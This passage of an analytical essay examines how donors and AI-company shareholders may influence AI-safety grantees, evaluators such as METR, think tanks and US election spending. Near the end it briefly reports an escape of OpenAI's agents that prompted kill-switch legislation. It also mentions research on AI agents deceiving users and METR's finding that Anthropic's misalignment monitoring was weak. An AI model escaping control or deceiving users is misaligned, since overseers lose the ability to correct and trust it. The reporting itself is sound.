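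Research on digital minds may have fared worse. Longview had a private fund for it, but by November 2026 the fund no longer had a working web page. Macroscopic still lists AI welfare among its priorities. Among groups that found other donors, the loss seems to have changed their sources of funding more than their public statements. This comparison leaves out projects that closed or never started, so it probably understates the effect.

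### SFF's limits on speech

SFF's rules are a more direct attempt to influence how grantees talk. In 2026 SFC, the company that runs SFF's grant process, said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse".

The rule against advocating violence is easy to follow, but the rule against inflaming debate is much vaguer because people disagree about what counts as inflammatory. Elmore argues that AI developers belong in jail, and Coxon accused two companies of gambling with people's lives. Some readers would find both statements inflammatory, while others would consider them fair things to say about a company that is risking extinction. Applicants who can't tell what SFC would consider inflammatory have a reason to avoid anything that might qualify.

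The rule weakens the simple version of the incentive argument because it makes the angriest warnings harder to fund. It also gives a small company some control over the tone of advocacy, which can affect its content. An advocate who must sound moderate may find it easier to ask for testing standards than for criminal penalties.

In a separate case, SFF acted on what a person had said in public. On 30 September 2026 it announced a recommendation to fund John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. It withdrew the recommendation on 3 October, saying it had since learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Its funders would not pay the rest of the award, although Wentworth had already received an earlier Speculation Grant. He published a response on 8 October.

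SFF cited its values, not the quality of Wentworth's research, so the case is poor evidence that donors control what grantees conclude about AI. It strongly suggests, however, that a grantee can lose money over speech, even after the award is announced. Some other recipients with unpaid awards may now be more careful about what they post, whether or not SFF wanted that.

### Disagreement among grantees

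The organisations these donors fund disagree more than they would if donors dictated a common message. MIRI and the Foundation for American Innovation received SFF money in the same round, but MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, while the Foundation is much friendlier to fast technological progress. Encode, another SFF grantee, works on legislation. Outside that round, Elmore has accused Yudkowsky of damaging the cause with his public behaviour and of once planning to reshape the world without asking anyone's consent. Shapira, an SFF evaluator who also volunteers for PauseAI US, defended Yudkowsky against her.

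People the network funds also criticise Anthropic, the company with which it has the closest ties. Nathan Calvin of Encode publicly listed Anthropic's recent failings, including a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. Dario Amodei replied at length, citing choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as refusing to sell to Chinese companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, a four-time SFF evaluator, calls some of the company's actions "deeply disappointing" and praises others.

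Grantees' disagreements about whether to pause AI are good evidence that donors don't centrally direct what they say. But donors may still have chosen these groups because they agree that AI is dangerous, and the disagreements are very little evidence either way on that.

The clearest break with Anthropic came on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, wrote in a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." It accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* adds that the centre accused Anthropic of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York. The critics also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop a promise to pause on its own if its safeguards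 were inadequate.

More than 1,000 people signed, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) also lists Guillaume Verdon, a leading voice of accelerationism, the movement to develop AI as fast as possible. He presumably signed for different reasons from someone who fears extinction, so the list shows wide distrust of Anthropic's image but not agreement about the danger.

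Open Philanthropy gave the centre about $9 million in general support in 2022 and 2023. The centre is also one of the SFF grantees that advise SFC about disputed grants. Tallinn, SFF's main donor, is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. The centre still attacked Anthropic, which it probably would not have done if its donors decided what it could say. But it also had other interests, since its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI.

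In its newsletter *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety argued that its own boldness was unusual. It wrote that safety organisations and researchers hold back from criticising Anthropic "for fear of losing future funding or career opportunities". It also described Anthropic's leadership as roughly the sole funder of the AI-safety field.

The second claim is wrong on the available figures. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune came from Facebook, supply more of the field's money than anyone else. But the fear of losing future funding is plausible. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and the public offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. An organisation might keep quiet now in the hope of a grant in 2028. The centre did not name any that had, and its own statement shows that organisations can resist the pressure. A fairer test will be whether grants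 to Anthropic's critics shrink over the next few years relative to grants to groups that said nothing.

### What medicine can and cannot teach

Medical researchers have measured the effect of funding on conclusions much more carefully. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane systematic review, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies.

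Sponsored studies reported favourable results on whether a treatment worked 1.27 times as often as independent studies. They reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 1.51. If 50 in 100 independent studies reached favourable conclusions, about 67 in 100 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often, which suggests that researchers added some of the optimism when they wrote up their findings.

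The usual signs of poor research did not explain the gap, and sponsored studies were better at concealing from participants which treatment they had received. A company can get a flattering answer without falsifying anything if it compares its drug with a weak alternative, measures the outcomes most likely to improve, or leaves disappointing trials unpublished. AI-safety researchers have similar freedom. A team that wants to find deception in an AI model can keep inventing scenarios until one produces it, and a company that wants reassurance can stop testing early.

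The review also gives an idea of how much to discount sponsored work. If sponsorship caused the whole difference, about a quarter of the favourable conclusions in sponsored studies would not have been favourable under independent funding (1 − 1/1.34 ≈ 0.25). The other three-quarters would have been favourable anyway, so a reader who threw out every sponsored study would lose far more good evidence than bad.

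That fraction does not apply to AI. A drug company earns money when a trial favours its product, but a philanthropist who funds a worrying study normally earns nothing from it. The philanthropist may still be attached to a belief, and the Cochrane figures do not measure how that affects research. Researchers have also run hundreds of drug trials on similar questions with countable outcomes, while no one can run trials of human extinction. The closest match to a sponsored drug trial is an AI company's report on the safety of its own model, because the company sells the product it is testing.

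Researchers could still run a version of the medical comparison on narrower questions, such as how often AI agents deceive their users. They would collect studies with different funders, hide the funders' names, and ask independent readers to rate the results and the conclusions. If donor-funded teams drew more alarming conclusions from similar results, the difference would measure how far they overstated their findings. The comparison would not reveal studies that donors had declined to fund.

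## Donors who own shares in AI companies

Some donors fund AI-safety work that examines companies they partly own. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation holds about a quarter of OpenAI.

A donor has a financial conflict of interest when a grant could change the value of something the donor owns. Selling the asset ends the conflict, but it does not change the donor's beliefs about AI or friendships with AI executives. Financial interests often occur alongside such beliefs and friendships. Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president, for example, gave him both a personal tie to the company and an interest in its share price.

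Critics accuse these shareholders of protecting Anthropic by denying money to its opponents, and of paying for regulation that would hurt its rivals. Holly Elmore makes the first charge, saying Coefficient Giving did this to PauseAI US. Bass (2026), who wants Congress to investigate Anthropic, made both charges in a post on X. He argued that the evaluator METR cannot risk harming Anthropic, and that the same money pays for alarm that will lead to "regulatory capture".

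The two charges imply different grants. A shareholder protecting Anthropic would avoid funding anyone campaigning to stop AI development, while one trying to handicap its rivals would favour rules with a high fixed cost. A compliance bill of $20 million would be a fifth of the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million, but about 0.02% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (Khaleej Times, 2026) put at $81 billion. But OpenAI and Google could pay it just as easily, so such a rule would do little to handicap Anthropic's main competitors.

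Neither accusation fits Tallinn's grants well. He funded SFF's $1.6 million award to MIRI in 2025, and the halt MIRI wants would presumably wipe out much of Anthropic's value. The speed limits and off-switch on his list of priorities would also apply to Anthropic.

### What Tallinn and Moskovitz own

Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's Series A, an early funding round, in 2021. FTX put in $500 million about a year later.

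Moskovitz reportedly moved a stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Bass says that the vehicle is Good Ventures, that the shares make up most of its portfolio, and that they were worth more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. These figures come from an opponent and need to be confirmed against the foundation's accounts. If they are right, the stake alone was worth more than seven times what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026.

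After such a transfer, Moskovitz no longer gains personally when the shares rise, but the foundation still does. If the foundation owned $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares and paid $1 million for a critical report that lowered the share price by 0.1%, it would lose $7.7 million that it could have spent on other grants. Even a donor who seeks no personal gain therefore has a reason to hesitate before funding Anthropic's critics.

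### Tallinn's defence

Tallinn has summed up his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors, perhaps on better terms. He also says that he gives more when he is richer, and that his giving is most needed if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should be worth most.

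The last argument is that the shares act as a kind of insurance. Suppose $100 million of AI shares would become $300 million if AI advanced quickly and $20 million if it stalled, while a diversified fund would become $160 million in either case. If both outcomes are equally likely, the two investments have the same average value. But if each dollar does twice as much good when AI advances quickly, the shares do as much good on average as $310 million would if AI stalled, compared with $240 million for the fund.

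That calculation assumes that the investment has no effect on AI itself, which Tallinn's critics dispute. One of them told him that Anthropic would have had a harder start without him and Moskovitz, that investing in a company looks like an endorsement, and that shareholders find it harder to speak against the company. The critic would have preferred people worried about AI to agree not to help another developer get started. He accepted that this would have alienated Anthropic's founders, and that the community would have lost its influence there and the investment returns.

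Tallinn conceded some of this. He had worried that investing would signal approval, and he discussed the risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares around the time he invested. He thought sympathetic investors might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure. He also agreed that it was an open question whether the safety work he had paid for made up for the extra competition. Still, he did not think the world would clearly have been better if he had declined to invest.

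Tallinn's claim that others would have invested is convincing about the money but much less so about the endorsement. Venture capitalists could have replaced his cheque, but few of them had spent years warning about AI. If his money made no difference, his main contribution may have been his reputation, which is close to Hoffman's argument about the 2017 grant to OpenAI. The critic also proposed an easy remedy, that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before investing, so that engineers considering a job there could read them. Tallinn replied that he could not recall having such concerns about a start-up outside AI. That does not answer the proposal, since AI companies are the ones at issue.

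### The coming money

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and restricted stock, or $1.1 trillion without them. The shares fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* gives a price of $126.00 on 4 December. OpenAI may go public as early as 2027.

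Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that they hold roughly 1.69 billion shares between them, or about 241 million each. At the offering price, one founder's pledge is therefore worth

241 million × 0.8 × $83 ≈ $16 billion

The table shows how much that figure has changed in a year. The last column is based on the assumption that the founder gives away 10% of the pledged money each year.

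| Date | Basis | One founder's pledge ($bn) | Giving per year at 10% ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Company valued at $380 billion | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| October 2026 | Last private price, about $59 a share | 11.3 | 1.1 |
| 18 November 2026 | Offering price, $83 | 16.0 | 1.6 |
| 25 November 2026 | Lowest price, $73.85 | 14.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 December 2026 | $126 | 24.3 | 2.4 |
| Hypothetical | 50% below the December price, $63 | 12.2 | 1.2 |

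The February figure comes from Transformer, which used an estimate that each founder owned 1.8% of the company. At the December price, one founder giving at this rate would give more each year than the thirteen funders in Manifund's bulletin together expected to give in 2026.

The founders may not give at that rate, or to AI safety. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, with no fixed timing or recipients (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders also cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year, although some may become available after about six months. When Dario Amodei set out the pledge in January, he presented it largely as a response to extreme concentration of wealth. According to the Treasury secretary, at least one founder plans to give to a US government savings programme for children (WFTV, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes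 for a charitable windfall*).

Employees are a separate source of money. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer ones. Canelakes cites an estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would bring another $53 billion from the company at $95 a share. Some of the shares are in donor-advised funds, which are accounts run by a charity that let a donor give assets now and recommend recipients later. US law does not require these accounts to pay out a minimum each year, so a large gift can stay in one for years.

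Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns outright. At $126 a share, they are worth about $107 billion. The board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The reported baseline is $83 a share, which puts the first threshold at $124.50. The shares passed that price on 4 December. Anthropic had not yet said how the fund would choose recipients or when it would start paying them.

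The founders would still have an interest in the company after giving away shares. Together they control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share. Sataua explains that each founder has a say in how to cast that vote as long as they hold at least 2% of the shares they had at the offering. A founder could therefore give away 98% of those shares and still help run the company that a grantee criticises, although a separate trust has the power to appoint most of the board.

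### What a fall in AI shares would do

If the seven founders gave away 10% of their pledged money each year and a fifth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $3.4 billion a year at the December share price. The founders have announced no such split. If the share price halved, the field would receive $1.7 billion a year, which is still close to the total the thirteen funders expected to give in 2026.

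For groups already relying on the money, the loss could be much worse than half. Funders promise grants several years ahead, so cuts fall first on new ones. Let V be the value of a funder's shares, r the fraction it spends each year and C the amount it has already promised for the year. The money available for new grants is

N = rV − C

A funder that holds $10 billion in shares and spends 10% a year has an annual budget of $1 billion. If it has already promised $300 million of that, it can make $700 million in new grants. If the shares then halve in value, its budget falls to $500 million and new grants fall to $200 million, a drop of 71%. If it had promised $600 million, it could make no new grants and would have to sell more than 10% of its shares at the low price to keep its promises.

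Coefficient Giving's funding commitments have grown quickly. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, writes that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures are spending faster partly because they expect considerably more money in coming years, from Good Ventures and other donors. The new commitments are for global health, but they could still affect AI grants, because if Good Ventures' assets shrank, it would have to meet its malaria commitments before expanding anything else. Reid does not say how much of the expected money depends on Anthropic's shares. If those shares really are more than half of Good Ventures' portfolio, a 50% fall in their value would cost it over a quarter of its assets.

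TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that a crash would shrink the budget for auditing AI just as the case for auditing it grew stronger. This is the opposite of Tallinn's insurance argument, and which is right depends on why the shares fall. If AI stops improving, the money shrinks when there is less need for it, as Tallinn would hope. If Anthropic merely loses customers to a rival with weaker safeguards, the need is as great as before. A serious accident would increase the need, and might also lower the share price of every AI company.

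Funders can protect themselves against a fall in share prices by selling shares early and keeping a few years' promised grants in cash or bonds. This gives up some of the gain that Tallinn's argument relies on, but it would let a group such as Redwood Research keep its staff through a crash. Anthropic's founders and most of its employees can't yet do much of this because their right to sell is limited.

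### Safeguards and what they leave out

On 22 October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that by default it will donate any shares it receives from future investments in companies that do AI-safety or biosecurity work to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys bed nets. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the purpose is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work "credibly independent". Coefficient expects to invest in several such companies, and the investments may total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

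The rule is a sacrifice, but it covers only future shares from Coefficient's own investments. It excludes the Anthropic stake that began with Moskovitz, which is probably worth far more. The words "by default" also allow exceptions.

Another gap is that Coefficient already gives heavily to the charity that will receive the shares. According to Coefficient Giving (2026), in August it provided $212 million of a $276 million grant for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If the charity later raised $200 million by selling donated shares, Coefficient could cut its own malaria grants by the same amount and spend the savings on AI, so it would still benefit from the shares. Nothing suggests that it plans to do this, and the charity says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion in new money over six years, which leaves ample room for both the share proceeds and Coefficient's grants. Coefficient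 could close the gap by promising to ignore the shares when it sets its malaria budget.

The rule also does not affect Coefficient's search for new donors. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new AI fortunes. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told him, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said he had basically no idea how much Anthropic's donors would give. But Coefficient hopes to advise those donors, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them even if it owns no shares.

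Astralis goes further by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It also takes none from governments or from political parties active in AI policy, and Manifund reports that no single donor dominates Astralis's pool. The policy keeps Anthropic's staff from gaining influence over Astralis, but it also turns away what may become the field's largest source of money. Manifund's description of the policy does not mention outside investors, so an investor like Tallinn could apparently still give. The policy also does not protect grantees, which can take money from both Astralis and Anthropic's employees in the same year.

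The OpenAI Foundation cannot avoid the conflict by refusing company money, because its endowment is its stake in OpenAI. Its board is also almost identical to the company's. A Foundation grant to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, includes another kind of protection. One SecureBio division works on detecting biological threats, and another evaluates AI models, including OpenAI's. The grant pays for the detection work and gives neither the Foundation nor OpenAI formal control over what SecureBio's staff say about models. The evaluators still know that a critical report could put their colleagues' next grant at risk.

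Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research organisation, doubts that arrangements like these can be enough. She argues that AI companies cannot be responsible for their own regulation or decide what their altruism requires, and that governments should do their own research on AI's harms (Gamboa 2026, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*). Public funding would not depend on share prices. Berger objects that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff and that philanthropy can move before regulators are ready.

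### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's October 2026 review is a useful test of the charge that Anthropic's shareholders buy lenient treatment. METR tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

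METR published the criticism on 20 October, six days before Anthropic's share-offering documents became public and about four weeks before the company set the offering price. An evaluator trying to protect the value of its funders' shares would have had strong reason to soften that wording or delay publication.

METR criticised the method but endorsed the conclusion, which a suspicious reader could say is what investors care about. But METR's reasons make this a poor endorsement. If the risk is low mainly because the models cannot yet do enough damage, the conclusion becomes less reassuring with each more capable model.

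Bass says that METR depends on funders whose wealth is in Anthropic shares, and concludes that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll". The conclusion is false even if the premise is true, because a foundation that owns shares in a company is not the company. METR has also had other support. In 2024 it announced funding through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many donors. The charge depends on how much of METR's budget comes from Anthropic's shareholders, which Bass's post does not establish. An evaluator could carry on after losing funders who supplied 5% of its income, but might have to dismiss most of its staff if they had supplied 60%.

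METR also relies on Anthropic for access to material such as the unpublished examples it judged. A company can therefore pressure an evaluator by threatening to withhold access, no matter who pays the evaluator's staff.

One critical review is good evidence against the claim that METR simply protects Anthropic, but it doesn't rule out a milder bias. A better test would be to compare METR's reviews of several companies and see whether METR accepts the same claim on less evidence from Anthropic than from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This comparison will matter more from spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees can start giving away their shares and METR may have to decide whether to accept such donations.

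## Policy staff, legislation and election spending

Donors who want new laws on AI can pay for experts to work in government offices, fund think tanks whose staff draft proposals and testify, fund lobbying groups, or spend on elections. The controversies of 2023 were about government staff and think tanks, and the money was mostly philanthropic. In the 2026 elections, most large donors whose names are public were executives, employees and investors in AI.

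### What US law allows

American tax and election law sets different limits for charities, advocacy groups and super PACs (political action committees that can raise unlimited sums).

| | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Advocacy group, 501(c)(4) | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | A small part of its work | No limit | Not its purpose |
| Elections | May not support or oppose candidates | Allowed, but not as its main activity | No limit, if it acts independently of candidates |
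| Donors' names | Usually private | Usually private | Public |
| Tax deduction for donors | Yes | No | No |

Under the US tax code, a charity can publish research on a bill or pay for a fellowship without counting either as lobbying. If it wants to lobby heavily, it normally needs a separate advocacy group, such as the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund.

Lawyers usually interpret the rule on advocacy groups to mean that less than half of a group's spending can go to election work, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. An ordinary PAC can give money directly to candidates but can accept at most $5,000 a year from each donor (The Intercept, 2026).

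Advocacy groups can also give to super PACs. The super PAC reports the group's name to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but not the names of the group's donors.

### Horizon's fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows.

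Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main allies on AI legislation, each with a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow joined Senator Richard Blumenthal's office straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal wanted to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, and his spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with that plan. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow worked mostly on a biotechnology commission, and a fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on a law to support chip manufacturing before joining the committee's permanent staff.

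Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. But Open Philanthropy had said in a 2022 document that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it did not expect any particular worldview. Formal screening may not have mattered much, because people worried about those risks were the most likely to apply.

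The fellows probably changed little federal law. Congress never passed Blumenthal's licensing plan, and WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (June 2026) reported that federal AI legislation was still stalled. Some offices could also have found fellows elsewhere, since TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science run similar programmes.

The effect on lawmakers' attention may have been larger. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Congress would neglect the bias, misinformation and loss of privacy that existing systems caused. A list of enacted laws would not show such neglect. The fellowships may also affect policy for a long time. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service.

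At least one funder besides Open Philanthropy did this. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt Futures, another of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisations, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office while Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The think tank RAND has advised US governments since the 1940s. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI, and in May it gave another $10 million for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants.

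That April, Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people in another policy network. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that he made this request because the plan was not final.

Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee in September, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI about six weeks later. Section 4 required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote that the order contained all six recommendations from the testimony. He also cited a December 2023 Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section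 4.

RAND said it contributed initial recommendations for some provisions and that its rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions. A spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order. Cruz's letter says Matheny openly acknowledged RAND's help, but both statements could be true if his staff did the work.

Some RAND employees also raised concerns about the organisation's AI work at a staff meeting. Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, interviewed Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter who had obtained a recording of the meeting. As Bordelon understood it, Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions to its grants beyond specifying the subject. But he said the money was hard to refuse, and that people in Washington who disliked the focus on extinction were reluctant to criticise it on the record.

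Of the cases in these investigations, RAND's is the best evidence that staff at a donor-funded organisation affected the text of a federal policy. The White House would probably have acted on AI safety without RAND, because the leading AI companies had already promised it in July 2023 to test their models before release. But without RAND, the reporting rules might have been narrower or vaguer. The grants probably did not change Alstott's or Matheny's opinions, since both had worked in Biden's White House and Politico described both as prominent effective altruists. Open Philanthropy's money more likely paid for staff and time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

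British policy changed during 2023. In March a government white paper dealt with existential risk in a few words. By September the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced an international summit on AI safety and a £100 million taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic, led the taskforce. Effective-altruist donors had funded three of the four organisations in one group of taskforce partners. The government denied that the movement was steering its policy.

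Groups worried about extinction had lobbied British ministers for years with much less success, so donors' money cannot explain the timing. ChatGPT had made the subject urgent, and the donor-funded groups had people ready to advise. Britain might well have set up a taskforce without them, but perhaps one that paid more attention to bias and privacy. The taskforce later became the AI Security Institute, which has outlasted Biden's order.

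### CSET and the Biden White House

Before he ran RAND, Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's money, $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Matheny then held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) shows, from records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, how he brought in a CSET colleague, Ben Buchanan, to work on AI policy.

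Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost. Open Philanthropy had funded the centre where Buchanan built his expertise, but the documents do not show that it paid for his government work.

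In office, Buchanan helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner pointed out that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls, and that Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Cruz had made a broader claim in 2024, that AI companies were influencing Biden's policy "from the inside". Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

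The restrictions would probably have been similar without him. Many national-security officials wanted to limit China's access to chips for military reasons, and the first Trump administration had already cut off much of Chinese company Huawei's supply. One skilled official can still affect how soon a rule appears and which chips it covers. The link to Anthropic's interests is weak, since the company was new in 2021 and wrote its letter in 2025. The article concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

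### Money and New York's RAISE Act

State laws have been easier to pass than federal ones. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who once worked for the data company Palantir, wrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the version that passed the legislature applied to AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue. It required them to publish safety protocols, report serious incidents to the state's attorney general, and ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in losses. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that made it less strict.

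Bores had entered a Democratic primary for Congress that October. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants one light federal law instead of state rules, made him its first major target. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that it began advertising against him in December. One advertisement claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried were backing Bores. Popular Information found this inaccurate. The connection was much looser, in that people associated with effective altruism had given to Bores and Bankman-Fried had once funded effective-altruist groups.

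Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, spent $8.2 million against Bores, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which compiles FEC filings. Four people gave almost all of the network's money from named donors. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them.

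Bores's supporters spent more. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), also based on FEC filings, shows that the super PAC of that name spent $15.03 million supporting him. It belongs to the Public First network, which favours stricter AI rules. About 74% of the PAC's income came from Public First Action, an advocacy group that does not have to name its donors, and about 20% came from a sister super PAC that does.

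Bores lost on 23 June 2026 to another Democrat, Micah Lasher. His side had outspent Think Big by nearly two to one, although Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler wrote in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Big Tech's money had "buried" him. WKAR reported before the vote that the advertising seemed to have mainly made him better known in a crowded field. His loss did not repeal his law, though it may have frightened legislators elsewhere.

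These sums exclude whatever either side spent on lobbying in New York while the bill was being negotiated. That lobbying could have affected the act's wording more than spending on the primary, because Hochul had already signed the act when most of the campaign money arrived.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The Stanford Review later reported 1,300 signers.

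Two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, provided organisational support. Encode, whose funders include SFF and the Future of Life Institute, began as a youth campaign. It co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, used to work at OpenAI.

Philanthropy therefore helped pay to organise the letter, but the people who signed it worked for AI companies, and many stood to lose money if a slowdown reduced the value of their shares. The nonprofits may have made it easier for employees of rival companies to act together, which would mean they amplified the effort rather than directed it.

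The Stanford Review also cites Adler's donation to Jobs and Democracy PAC as a link to Anthropic. Adler gave $10,000, according to FEC data, but that was about 0.05% of the PAC's income.

The legislative response to the escape of OpenAI's agents began before the letter. Congressman Ted Lieu introduced his AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after the companies disclosed the incident and five days before the letter. Congressman Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act the same day. The Stanford Review notes that Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu's campaign committee and first among contributors to Obernolte's. Federal law bars companies from giving their own money to candidates, so such rankings normally count gifts from employees and company PACs.

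Lawmakers also knew a good deal about the incident before they heard from donor-funded experts. Mowshowitz quotes an observer of that autumn's Senate hearing on rogue AI, who reported that senators of both parties already knew the details and that one asked whether Congress should simply ban AI systems from improving themselves. The news had probably done more to alarm the senators than the witnesses had, though witnesses from groups such as METR could help them turn that alarm into specific rules.

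### Company money and personal money in 2026

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, which is often described as Anthropic's political group. But Anthropic (2026) states that both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that the group cannot use them to influence any candidate's election.

Anthropic also probably supplied less than half of the group's money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported on 30 June that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then. If the second gift brought the total to at least $100 million, Anthropic's share was 40% or less. Most other donors have not been named publicly, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from philanthropists, AI employees or anyone else.

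Anthropic's gifts can still help the group's election work indirectly. If the group must spend less than half of its money on elections, spending $40 million on public education lets it spend almost $40 million of other donors' money on candidates.

Anthropic's employees also gave $3.15 million of their own money to the Public First super PAC, out of the $4.91 million it raised by the end of September, according to Citation Needed's *Public First* and Transformer's *Public First* (2026). Dario Amodei gave $1 million of the employees' total. Neither Moskovitz nor Jaan Tallinn appears among the largest named donors to the network's super PACs, though either could have given to Public First Action without a public record.

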